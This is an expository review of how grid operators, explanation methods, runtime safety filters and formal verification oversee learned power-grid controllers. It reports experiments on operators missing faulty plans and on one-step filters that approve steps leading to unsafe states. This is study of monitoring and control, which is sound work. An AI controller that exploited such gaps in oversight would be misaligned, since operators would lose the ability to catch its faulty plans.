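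A grid operator might have expected a controller to close a coupler that it left open. The backward model could generate a similar state in which line L7 is in service, which would suggest that the controller left the coupler open because L7 is out. Control rooms already have power flow programs for the forward prediction, so only the backward model would be new. The generated state is a prediction, so engineers should give it to the controller and check whether it closes the coupler.

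### Convincing explanations can be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the controller computes. People cannot judge faithfulness by how sensible an explanation sounds, because it may just match what they expected.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about learned controllers. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

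They then tested a popular claim about the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to show that the controller had learned to aim for gaps. If it had, the highlighting should have followed the gap when they moved it sideways, but it did not.

Engineers could test a grid explanation in a similar way. If attribution ranks line 25 highest, they can change demand in the simulator and recalculate the flows so that line 25 is no longer overloaded, then see whether the controller still proposes the same redispatch. If it does, the overload was probably not the reason. If they edit only the loading on line 25, they will again be testing an impossible grid.

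Faster explanation methods can add further errors. For 300 scenarios, Li and colleagues needed 11,592 seconds with ordinary SHAP and 23 seconds with Deep-SHAP, partly because Deep-SHAP used fewer samples. On average, 82.4% of Deep-SHAP's five most important inputs also appeared in SHAP's top five. In the worst case, only two of the five did, so an operator could receive two quite different explanations of the same decision.

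A substitute model can also predict a controller's actions using different information from the controller. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model based on race could predict the program's output fairly well, even though the program doesn't use race. Similarly, Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree often chooses the same action as its teacher, but relies mostly on busbars instead of line loadings.

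### Experiments with people

Two experiments tested whether explanations help people understand a learned controller. Neither involved power grids or professional operators.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) recruited 270 students and online participants for *xSRL*. The controller had to steer an object to a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forced it to take bad actions. One group saw numerical estimates of future reward and future risk for selected moments. Another saw a graph of the controller's overall behaviour, with similar states grouped together and arrows for its actions. A third saw the xSRL explanation, which adds these estimates to the graph. Each group was split across three safety methods, making nine conditions of 30 people each.

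Participants watched videos, then answered questions about what the controller would probably do in a risky state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers, no safety method | Correct answers, with safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped more than the numbers. Adding the numbers to the graph made no difference when the controller had no safety method, and produced only ten more correct answers out of 270 when the controller had one. Participants also had to pick the safer of two controllers. For one safety method, 83% chose correctly with the graph alone and 70% with the graph and the numbers, a difference of four people. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment did not measure how much people would have understood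 from the videos alone.

Shefin and colleagues separately measured how well xSRL's graphs predicted the controllers' actions. The graphs correctly predicted 63.4% of actions for the original controller without attacks and 31.7–42.8% for the controllers under attack or with a safety method. Participants using xSRL answered 81% of questions correctly about the safety method they understood best, even though the graphs predicted only 34% of that controller's actions. The questions were broad enough to answer from a graph that was often wrong in detail, but an operator approving a particular switching action needs the details to be right.

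Singh and colleagues tested their world-model explanations on 70 online participants. A simulated robot tried to make coffee in a game, but the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture of what the robot had expected for each snapshot. Participants then chose an object and a phrase describing what had happened to it. There were 16 combinations, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

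| Change to the game | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and participants needed no extra time, averaging 3.55 minutes per case with explanations and 3.68 without. They also reported a lighter mental workload. But the researchers had deliberately trained the robot so narrowly that small changes would defeat it, and participants knew that something had gone wrong. An operator checking a proposed plan must first notice that there is a problem, usually before anything has failed.

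The explanation group also reported more trust, although the robot had failed or performed inefficiently in every case they saw. They may have trusted the explanations rather than the robot. That distinction would matter in a control room, because a clear explanation of a bad plan should make an operator less willing to approve it.

### Should controllers be readable from the start?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should use models that people can read instead of explaining networks. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its user cannot tell when. It also leaves engineers with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. People often have information that the program lacks. If a rule is readable, an operator who knows that technicians are working at a substation can see whether the rule takes this into account.

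She also disputes that readable models must perform worse. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it helped the team find and correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for such decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

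By that rule, Dmitruka and Freivalds's teacher should not control a grid, since the tree did better. But the New York project predicted failures and did not choose actions, and a tree that works on 14 substations may not work on hundreds. In Bastani and colleagues' hardest test, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read in practice, and still scored slightly below the network (4,014 points against 4,189).

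A more basic difficulty is that people can understand a rule without being able to foresee its consequences. The greedy program that Manczak and colleagues tested takes whichever action looks best for the next five minutes, but nobody could tell from reading that rule that it would fail in every scenario with random outages. *SPOT* gives the general reason. Each decision affects which states the controller meets later, so people cannot judge a rule by looking at its decisions separately.

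Bastani and colleagues found the same problem in a much smaller tree, which had 31 nodes and played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in 50 trial runs. A program that searches for counterexamples then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, though it may have had other weaknesses. The researchers needed the search to discover the fault, but because the tree was readable, they could then find the faulty decision and correct it by adding one question at the top.

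Some methods try to explain several actions together. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) joins copies of a network end to end, one for each step, and looks for a small set of inputs that guarantees the whole sequence of actions. For a three-action plan, the explanation might be that one line's loading and another line's outage guarantee all three actions, whatever the other measurements are. The method also needs an exact description of how each action affects the next state, which for a grid includes the power flow equations.

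*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) describes a method that simulates many possible futures under the controller from the present state and groups similar ones into a tree with a limited number of branches. Suppose a controller proposes splitting a substation at 14:00. The tree might show that the controller closes the coupler again by evening in 70% of the simulated futures and opens a line at 15:00 in the other 30%. The operator could then check these later actions before approving the split. But with few branches, a rare future that ends in an overload may share a branch with harmless ones, so the operator would also need to see the worst case in each branch.

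## What operators catch and what they miss

Simulations, shortlists and explanations can give operators reasons to reject a bad plan. Only experiments with people can show whether operators do reject bad plans and approve good ones. Most experiments so far have measured other things, such as how easy a tool is to use or how often people accept its advice.

### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would show operators a mixture of sound and faulty plans without telling them which were which. Some of the faults should appear only when actions combine, as when two lines are each safe to open alone but not together. The test would measure the share of faulty plans operators detected, the share of sound plans they wrongly rejected, and the time they took. It would also compare short and long plans to see whether checking gets worse as more actions are combined.

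The test must measure both how often operators accept faulty plans and how often they reject sound ones, because operators can always catch more faults by rejecting more plans. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 plans are faulty, and an operator becomes more suspicious after a bad experience.

| Operator | Faulty plans caught | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 of 20 (80%) | 98 of 980 (10%) |
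| After | 19 of 20 (95%) | 310 of 980 (32%) |

Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faulty plans the operator detects, F is the share of sound plans the operator rejects, and z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. Here d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 before the bad experience and 1.64 + 0.48 = 2.12 afterwards. The operator catches more faults but also rejects more sound plans, and is no better at telling good plans from bad ones. An aid that improves checking should raise d′.

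Even before the bad experience, only 16 of the operator's 114 rejections are correct, or about one in seven. An operator whose objections usually prove wrong may well start to object less.

A check that finishes too late can be useless. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect (*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*). If a line will disconnect at 14:20 and a plan takes eight minutes to carry out, the operator has to decide by 14:12. If the plan arrives at 14:05, the operator has seven minutes to check it, so a test should count a fault noticed in the eighth minute as missed.

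Such a test is difficult to run because real faults are probably rare. If 2% of plans are faulty, an operator has to check 50 plans on average to see one faulty one. Researchers could make half the plans faulty to save time, but operators who keep finding faults will probably look harder than they would in a control room.

No known test of this kind has involved grid operators. The closest is a study of GridOptions, TenneT's planning tool, but the study included no faulty plans.

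### The GridOptions user study

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. GridOptions is not a learned controller, but its users also have to judge plans they did not make.

The eight operators had separate sessions in the control room, where each filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers noted whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed. Three operators returned for a second session, in which the researchers recorded them working freely on a few larger tasks and asked them about workload and usability. Two of the three had done very well in the first session. The researchers chose the third because that operator had done less well, to see whether unfamiliarity with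 the tool affected the results.

| Measure | Score (0–100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the substation diagrams at the end, and two needed help more often. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help in their work.

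The researchers divided the use of the tool into 20 steps, from deciding to look for congestion to choosing a plan. In the last two, the operator opens a substation diagram and reads which switches the plan would change. The recordings show that operators sometimes skipped these two steps because they already knew the switching actions.

Skipping the diagram is a sensible way to save time on a familiar plan, but the operator is then checking a remembered plan, which may differ from the one on the screen. If the new plan moved one extra line to another busbar, the summary table might look much as usual and the operator would miss the change. Longer plans have more steps that could differ, and operators are less likely to remember them correctly.

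The study could not show whether anyone would have made this mistake, because it included no case in which the tool gave a poorer solution. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether operators can detect and deal with such a case.

High usability scores don't show how well operators check plans. An operator who opened every expected table and then approved whatever plan was at the top could complete all the tasks, follow the designers' steps and report almost no workload. Someone who checked an unfamiliar plan thoroughly might report a higher workload. The trust score is also hard to interpret, because the right amount of trust depends on how often the tool is wrong. The operators' own company had built the tool, which may have made their ratings more generous.

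GridOptions gives operators a choice of several plans, which its designers expect to discourage both blind acceptance and needless rejection. That is plausible, but they would need many faulty plans to test it. If each of the eight operators had received one faulty plan and all eight had caught it, the true detection rate could still have been as low as 69%, at 95% confidence.

### Advice in simulated chemical plants

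In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people working with and without a learned controller's advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They report 47 participants, but their two groups, 23 without advice and 25 with it, add up to 48.

Each participant dealt with three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off many alarms at once, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the plant repaired the fault.

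Both groups had written procedures on the screen. The group with advice also had a box that named the likely cause of the problem, sometimes before any alarm, and listed what to do. The advice came from two programs, the first of which used expert knowledge and physical equations to identify the fault and give a range for each setting. The second, a learned controller, then proposed an exact value, which the participant saw only if it was within the range. For example, if the range was 3 to 6 and the controller proposed 8, the box showed only the range.

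| Measure | Group with advice, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
| Accuracy in following the procedure | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Plant diagrams opened | Fewer |
| Success in recovering the plant | About the same |
| Overall performance | Lower |
| Workload | Lower |
| Awareness of the situation | Lower |

People worked faster with the advice but were no better at rescuing the plant. The awareness results are also concerning, because an operator needs to know the state of the plant to recognise bad advice. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the system increased awareness, but the comparison between the groups suggests that it reduced it. They describe the analysis as exploratory, so these differences are more leads for further experiments than firm findings.

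Participants who received advice opened fewer diagrams, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advice made the task simpler. It could also mean that these participants checked less. Within this group, those who thought it important to validate the advice opened more diagrams.

The experiment could not measure how well people detect bad advice, because the researchers treated the learned controller's values as optimal and counted any different setting as an error. A participant who noticed a wrong value and refused to use it would have scored worse. Under these conditions, checking could only slow participants down. One participant who relied mainly on the written procedures recovered more slowly and had more alarms than one who relied on the advice. This compares only two people, and the result might have been reversed if the advice had been faulty.

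Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used the same kind of plant with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, divided into four groups of 23. The first group had no aids, the second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these plus AI advice. This is a good design for separating the effect of the advice from the effect of a better screen.

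Their results for the second group also show why an operator's agreement with a recommended setting is a poor measure of success. In the hardest scenario, fewer people in this group than in the first let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034), yet the group's cooling settings were further from those in the written procedure (p = 0.008). The researchers made about 30 such comparisons between the two groups, so one or two would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance.

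### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. The opposite mistake, wrongful rejection, is turning down sound advice. On a power grid, automation bias could let a faulty plan overload a line, while wrongful rejection could leave an overload in place or make the grid company pay for unnecessary redispatch.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on air traffic control, mentions two air accidents to which improper reliance on automation contributed. They illustrate the mistakes of rejecting correct automated advice and of trusting automation when it is not doing what is expected. In 2002, a crew over Überlingen, Germany, followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a climb command from their collision-avoidance system, and hit another aircraft. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Flight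 214 relied on the automatic throttle to maintain their speed when it was not doing so, and crashed short of the runway in San Francisco.

The same operator can reject good plans at one time and accept bad ones at another. People often expect an automated adviser to be an expert before they have used it. According to research that Westin reviews, they lose more trust after its errors than after a human adviser's, and they regain it more slowly. If a controller proposes one bad plan in its first month, operators might therefore reject its good plans for months. After a long run of good plans, they might be too ready to accept a bad one.

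Some people accept advice that they believe is wrong. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* describes an earlier experiment in which undergraduates used a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20% of the time. One group agreed with the aid in most trials, including those where it was wrong. The researcher suggested that they wanted to find out how reliable the aid was without mixing in their own mistakes. Grid operators cannot safely learn a controller's error rate this way.

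### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People may also judge advice by how closely it resembles what they would have done. Westin calls this resemblance strategic conformance and tested its effect with 16 professional air traffic controllers in Ireland, three of whom were close to finishing their on-the-job training.

The controllers first worked without advice on short simulated traffic scenarios. In each, two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the controller had to change the heading or speed of at least one. Two weeks later, the same controllers worked on the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions were the controller's own solutions from the first session, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the points on them,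 and the controllers reported that they did not recognise their own work.

Each controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. The researchers had told them that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way.

| Source of the suggestion | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |

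The controllers accepted familiar suggestions more often and more quickly, but they also rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions based on their own solutions (25%). TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives 61 (23.8%).

Traffic had almost as large an effect as familiarity. The controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure led them to evaluate the suggestions less thoroughly, though they may just have needed more help when they were busy. If grid operators behave the same way, they will check least on busy mornings like the one in December when Baidu's controller took 20 actions in four hours.

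Westin, Borst and Hilburn then tried to find out why people had rejected their own solutions. They had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solve the same disguised conflict four times. Ten were consistent across all four attempts by at least one of four definitions, which included moving the same aircraft each time and having the same aircraft pass behind the other. A controller could be consistent by one definition but not by another. Some rejections in the Irish experiment may therefore have come from people whose preferences had changed. Others may have come from the researchers' choice of what to replay, since some of the "own" solutions were averages over several attempts.

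The five experienced Swedish controllers behaved very differently from the Irish ones. They received 20 suggestions, some labelled as a human controller's and some as automated, and accepted 19. Two participants said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, and one commented that there was "no reason to distrust them". The 95% acceptance rate therefore overstates how often the controllers agreed with the suggestions.

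The nine trainees accepted 26 of 36 suggestions. Half of the suggestions came with a more detailed display of which headings and speeds would cause a conflict. The trainees said this display made it easier to understand why the adviser had suggested a solution, but they accepted just as many suggestions without it. An explanation can feel helpful without changing decisions, although 36 decisions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

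Every suggestion in these experiments was safe, so they cannot show how often air traffic controllers would catch a dangerous one. The experiments found that acceptance depends on familiarity and time pressure, neither of which makes a plan safe. Grid operators may reject a correct plan because a learned controller combined switching actions in an unusual way, and may more easily accept a faulty plan that follows their usual style. These effects could be weaker on a grid, where operators often have minutes or hours to decide, than in air traffic control, where the controllers had seconds.

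Westin warns designers that a system that imitates its user's style can gain trust regardless of how well it performs. Westin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a new advisory system could start with familiar solutions and gradually introduce better ones that the user would not have chosen, much as a trainer would. Operators might then extend the trust they gained from easy, familiar plans to complicated ones that need a fresh check.

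### What operators themselves expect

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (2026). The operators said that a more volatile grid requires more active balancing. They considered automation essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of earlier experiences with too many tools and outdated systems.

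The survey covered a small group's attitudes and did not test performance, but it suggests that these operators would not approve a new controller's plans simply out of enthusiasm. Their experience of tool overload also matters, because a busy operator has a reason to skip a check that means opening another program. Koster describes similar conditions at TenneT, where operators face more frequent congestion and must piece together information from many separate systems.

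AI4REALNET, which helped fund the GridOptions study, ran its grid benchmark in 2026. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report the benchmark scores of controllers, with no operator checking their actions. No results from tests with people have come to light in the project's 2026 work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) does involve people, but to assess the AI agents. A controller that does well in such a test will make fewer mistakes for people to catch, but its score does not measure how many of the remaining mistakes people at a grid company would notice.

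### Losing the skill to check

Operators who spend more time approving plans than making them may gradually get worse at both. Without regular practice in trying remedies by hand, they may not know enough to suspect that a proposed plan is faulty or that a simpler one exists. Mancuso et al. (2025), citing Bainbridge (1983), write that automation in general can reduce operators' workload while making them more dependent on it and less prepared for failures.

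The GridOptions operators were senior staff with long experience of the grid, so they already knew the actions and could skip the switching diagrams. A new operator who had mostly approved finished plans might skip them out of habit, without that knowledge.

A short experiment would miss this kind of change. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms, most of them in medicine. Only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose comparing people with different histories. The figures below are invented to illustrate this comparison for grid operators on the hundredth day of a trial.

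| Operator's history | Correct decisions on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had advice | 80% |
| Receives advice for the first time that day | 88% |
| Has had advice every day | 84% |
| Had advice until then, but not that day | 72% |

Advice immediately produces a gain of 8 percentage points (88 − 80). As people get used to it, their performance falls by 4 points (84 − 88), which Wang and Baiocchi call the habituation effect. A conventional trial would compare only people who always had advice with people who never did, and would show a gain of 4 points (84 − 80). It would not measure the loss of 8 points when the advice is removed (72 − 80). This last difference is the skilling effect, and a negative value means that people have lost some of their own ability.

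On a grid, operators' loss of planning skill would matter most if the controller became unavailable or unreliable during an unusual emergency. It could also do harm while the controller was working, because operators who can no longer devise a good plan are less likely to notice when the controller proposes a bad one.

Mussi and colleagues argue that AI systems for critical infrastructure must preserve human skills, and Koster reports that TenneT's control-room programme aims to avoid deskilling operators. To maintain their skills, operators could sketch their own solution before they see the controller's, at least when there is time. They could also practise regularly without the controller and review simulated plans with hidden faults. These exercises would take working hours, but they would give the company a record of what its operators catch.

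Measuring skill loss properly would be harder. Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some people always have advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at different times. With eight operators, as at TenneT, a company could put only about two in each of the four groups, so it would probably have to run the trial with other grid companies.

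## Automatic safety filters and formal proofs

No known experiment has measured how many faulty plans grid operators would catch, so a grid company has good reason to let a program reject the plainly unsafe ones first. A safety filter is a fixed program that tests each proposed action just before execution and blocks or replaces any that fail. Engineers can also attempt a formal proof, which means analysing a neural network before it enters service to try to show mathematically that it can never give certain unsafe answers.

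### From proposal to veto

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built a filter for learned controllers in Grid2Op. At each step, the controller proposes an action, and the filter simulates the grid one step ahead with that action in place. If the highest line loading stays within a limit, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter vetoes it and substitutes another. The action carried out is therefore

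a = ã if max ρ(s, ã) ≤ ρ_max, and a = P(s, ã) otherwise

Here ã is the proposed action, s is the state of the grid, the maximum runs over all lines, and P(s, ã) is the substitute.

Malik describes two substitutes for a rejected proposal. In the main text, the filter searches a short list of precomputed actions for one that passes the test and changes as few of the proposed controls as possible, with ρ_max typically set to 1. In the appendix, the filter replaces the proposal with no action, and ρ_max is 0.98. Suppose a controller proposes opening a line and redispatching two power stations, and the simulation predicts a loading of 1.07. The first version might keep the redispatch and leave the line closed, while the second would drop the whole proposal.

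Doing nothing can be unsafe. If a line is already at 1.20 and the controller proposes a change that would lower it to 1.05, the proposal fails the test and the second version leaves the line at 1.20. On an overloaded grid, a filter needs to compare the proposal with doing nothing as well as with a fixed limit.

Malik tested the filter in 20 runs on a grid with 14 substations, forcing a line outage in each run. A run lasted at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. One controller was an ordinary neural network trained with PPO. The other had a learned upper level that chose from a predefined set of topology actions and a lower level that checked each choice before carrying it out.

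| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no filter | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Ordinary network with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter roughly tripled the ordinary network's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. The average peak loading was still 1.14, although Malik says that the filter always enforces this limit. The outage itself may have caused some of these overloads, and the filter can do little when none of its substitutes passes the test.

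The two-level controller did best, but its filter intervened only about five times across all 20 runs, so most of the improvement must have come from better proposals. Malik reports no stress test of this controller without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

On a larger grid with 59 lines, every version survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary network with no filter. The unfiltered network's average peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level controller with a filter. These runs were too easy to show whether the filter prevents blackouts.

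The filter also tests only the grid as it stands, not N-1 security. This gap is serious because, according to the appendix, the controller could only do nothing or open a single line, and opening a line often leaves less spare capacity to absorb an outage.

Even so, a filter is easy to add to an existing control room. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the same filter can check actions proposed by a learned controller, a conventional planning program or a person. Engineers can also learn from the number of vetoes. If it rises from one a day to twenty, the grid has probably changed in a way that the controller's training did not cover.

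### Steering a controller towards lower risk

Simulating every possible action takes time. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids*, trained a second neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after each action. When the grid is under stress, their program keeps only the actions with the lowest predicted loadings. On their largest grid, this left 512 out of 73,357. It then adjusts the controller's score for each remaining action:

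adjusted score = controller's score − β × predicted loading / τ

The constants β and τ set how strongly the prediction counts. The program turns the adjusted scores into probabilities and draws an action.

This makes risky actions less likely but does not forbid them. Suppose β is 1, τ is 0.1, and two actions on the shortlist have predicted loadings of 0.9 and 1.1. The adjustment subtracts 9 points from the first and 11 from the second, which favours the safer action by 2 points. If the controller originally scored the riskier action 3 points higher, that action still leads by 1 point, and the program chooses it about 73% of the time, even though its predicted loading is an overload. A grid company that wanted a firm limit would have to add a veto.

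Dogoulis and Cordy tested the method on five unseen weeks for each of three grids.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with risk predictions | Strongest comparison program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 steps | 2,017 steps | 2,017 steps |
| 36 substations | 1,391 steps | 1,774 steps | (higher reward) |
| 118 substations | 113 steps | 435 steps | 718 steps |

On the largest grid, the method kept the system running for about a day and a half of a full week, which has 2,017 steps. The strongest program on that grid was a specialised one adapted from the winner of a 2023 contest. On the two smaller grids, the strongest program simulated the candidate actions one step ahead and took the best. On the middle grid, acting on the risk predictions earned about 95% of that program's reward in a two-hundredth of the time.

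The method takes only one action each time it intervenes, although the rules for the largest grid allow several at once. Dogoulis and Cordy think this limit explains part of the gap between the method and the specialised program.

### Safe steps that lead to a dead end

Both methods check only one step ahead, so neither tests a whole plan. In the invented example below, a town is supplied by a small local power station and three identical lines, each with a limit of 130 MW. Once a maintenance crew starts work on a line, that line can't return to service for at least half an hour, and the local station can raise its output by only 5 MW every five minutes.

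| Time | Action | Town's demand | Local station | Lines in service | Loading of each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | None | 300 MW | 60 MW | 3 | 0.62 |
| 10:05 | Open line A for maintenance | 300 MW | 60 MW | 2 | 0.92 |
| 10:10 | Reduce the local station by 10 MW to save money | 300 MW | 50 MW | 2 | 0.96 |
| 10:15 | Raise the local station by 5 MW | 320 MW | 55 MW | 2 | 1.02 |

A one-step filter with a loading limit of 1 would approve the actions at 10:05 and 10:10. By 10:15, demand has risen, and the only permitted action that can prevent an overload is cutting off 5 MW of customers. The mistake was the action at 10:10. If the station had stayed at 60 MW, it could have reached 65 MW by 10:15, and the loading would have been 0.98.

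Engineers in other fields have long known about this problem. *HumanHalo* (2025), on robots that move among people, states that its one-step safety rule does not guarantee that the robot will have a safe move at the next step. The usual remedy is to require that each action leave a safe way to continue. In model predictive shielding, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes, the program simulates the proposed action, followed by a fixed backup policy. It accepts the action only if the backup policy would keep the system within its limits. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy at once. With "raise the local station as fast as possible" as the backup, this test would have rejected the reduction at 10:10, provided the forecast included the rise in demand.

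The backup must also end in a safe state. A robot among stationary obstacles can stop, but operators cannot stop a grid, because demand and wind keep changing. The closest equivalent might be a configuration that meets N-1 security for every forecast over the next few hours, with enough reserve in the power stations to correct small errors. Someone has to choose how many hours and how much reserve, and stricter choices will make the filter reject more of the useful plans.

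*Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that the unused part of an approved sequence can serve as the backup for later steps, as long as the system behaves exactly as the model predicts. For example, if a program has approved a five-step plan that ends in a safe state and finds no acceptable new proposal after step two, it can continue with steps three to five.

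Operators often pause between changes, so a filter for their plans should also test whether they can safely stop after each step. If the filter vetoes one action, it should send the entire plan back for recalculation, because the remaining actions may not be safe without the vetoed one.

### What a formal proof covers

A filter checks each action as it arises. Formal verification tries to prove in advance how a neural network will respond to every input in a given range. Testing individual inputs cannot do this, because even a narrow range of line loadings contains infinitely many values.

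*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the basic problem using the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network violates the safety property if f(x) is in Y for at least one input x in X. A verification program tries to find such an input, called a counterexample, or prove that none exists. If it runs out of time, the answer remains unknown.

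The most common building block of these networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so z = max(0, u), where u is the unit's input and z its output. A verification program can replace this formula with a set of constraints and a variable r that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ u − u_min(1 − r), z ≤ u_max r

Here u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest values u can take. The constraints force z to be 0 when r is 0 and to equal u when r is 1.

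Suppose a controller with one such unit decides whether to split a substation based only on the loading x of a nearby line. It calculates u = 10x − 9 and z = max(0, u), then splits the substation if y = 2z − 0.5 is above zero. Engineers want to prove that it never splits the substation when x is between 0.80 and 0.92.

Over this range, u lies between −1 and 0.2. The program looks for the highest possible y by considering both values of r.

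- If r = 0, then z = 0 and y = −0.5.
- If r = 1, then z = 10x − 9. The highest value is 0.2, at x = 0.92, which gives y = −0.1.

The highest possible y is below zero, so the property holds for every loading in the range. If the engineers extend the range to 0.95, the second case gives z = 0.5 and y = 0.5, and the program returns x = 0.95 as a counterexample. Tests at loadings of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 would all have passed.

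Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 150 units can have up to 2¹⁵⁰, although a good program can rule out most of them without examining each one. Faster methods calculate bounds on each unit's output and carry them through the network. These bounds always contain the true values but can be too wide. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. A program that bounds each unit separately would conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. It can narrow this result by splitting the input range into smaller pieces, which takes more computing time.

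### Proofs for power-system networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, were the first to apply this approach to power systems. Their networks classified grid states as safe or unsafe, in some cases by N-1 security, but did not control anything. For a 150-unit network on a 9-bus grid, the program took 5.5 seconds on average to find how far the inputs could change without changing the classification. For a 400-unit network on a 162-bus grid, it had no answer after 50 minutes. When they retrained the larger network with 80% of its weights set to zero, the program took 22 seconds.

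They also found inputs that accurate networks misclassified. On a 14-bus grid, one network classified 99.8% of test states correctly, yet changing the inputs of one safe state by 0.5% made the network misclassify it as unsafe. Adding such cases to the training data raised a network's accuracy on unseen data from 97.8% to 99.5% on the 9-bus grid.

Proving what a neural network will output does not show that the output is correct. One of the networks for the 9-bus grid provably classified every state in a certain region as safe, but that region was slightly larger than the actual safe region. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could discover this only by comparing the network with a conventional security calculation.

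Later work studied neural networks that solve optimal power flow, the task of setting power stations' output to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking any limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the worst violation such networks could cause on grids with up to 300 buses. Some guaranteed worst cases were about ten times larger than the worst violations found by ordinary testing. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) used the DC approximation on grids with up to 1,354 buses and allowed up to six hours for each problem.

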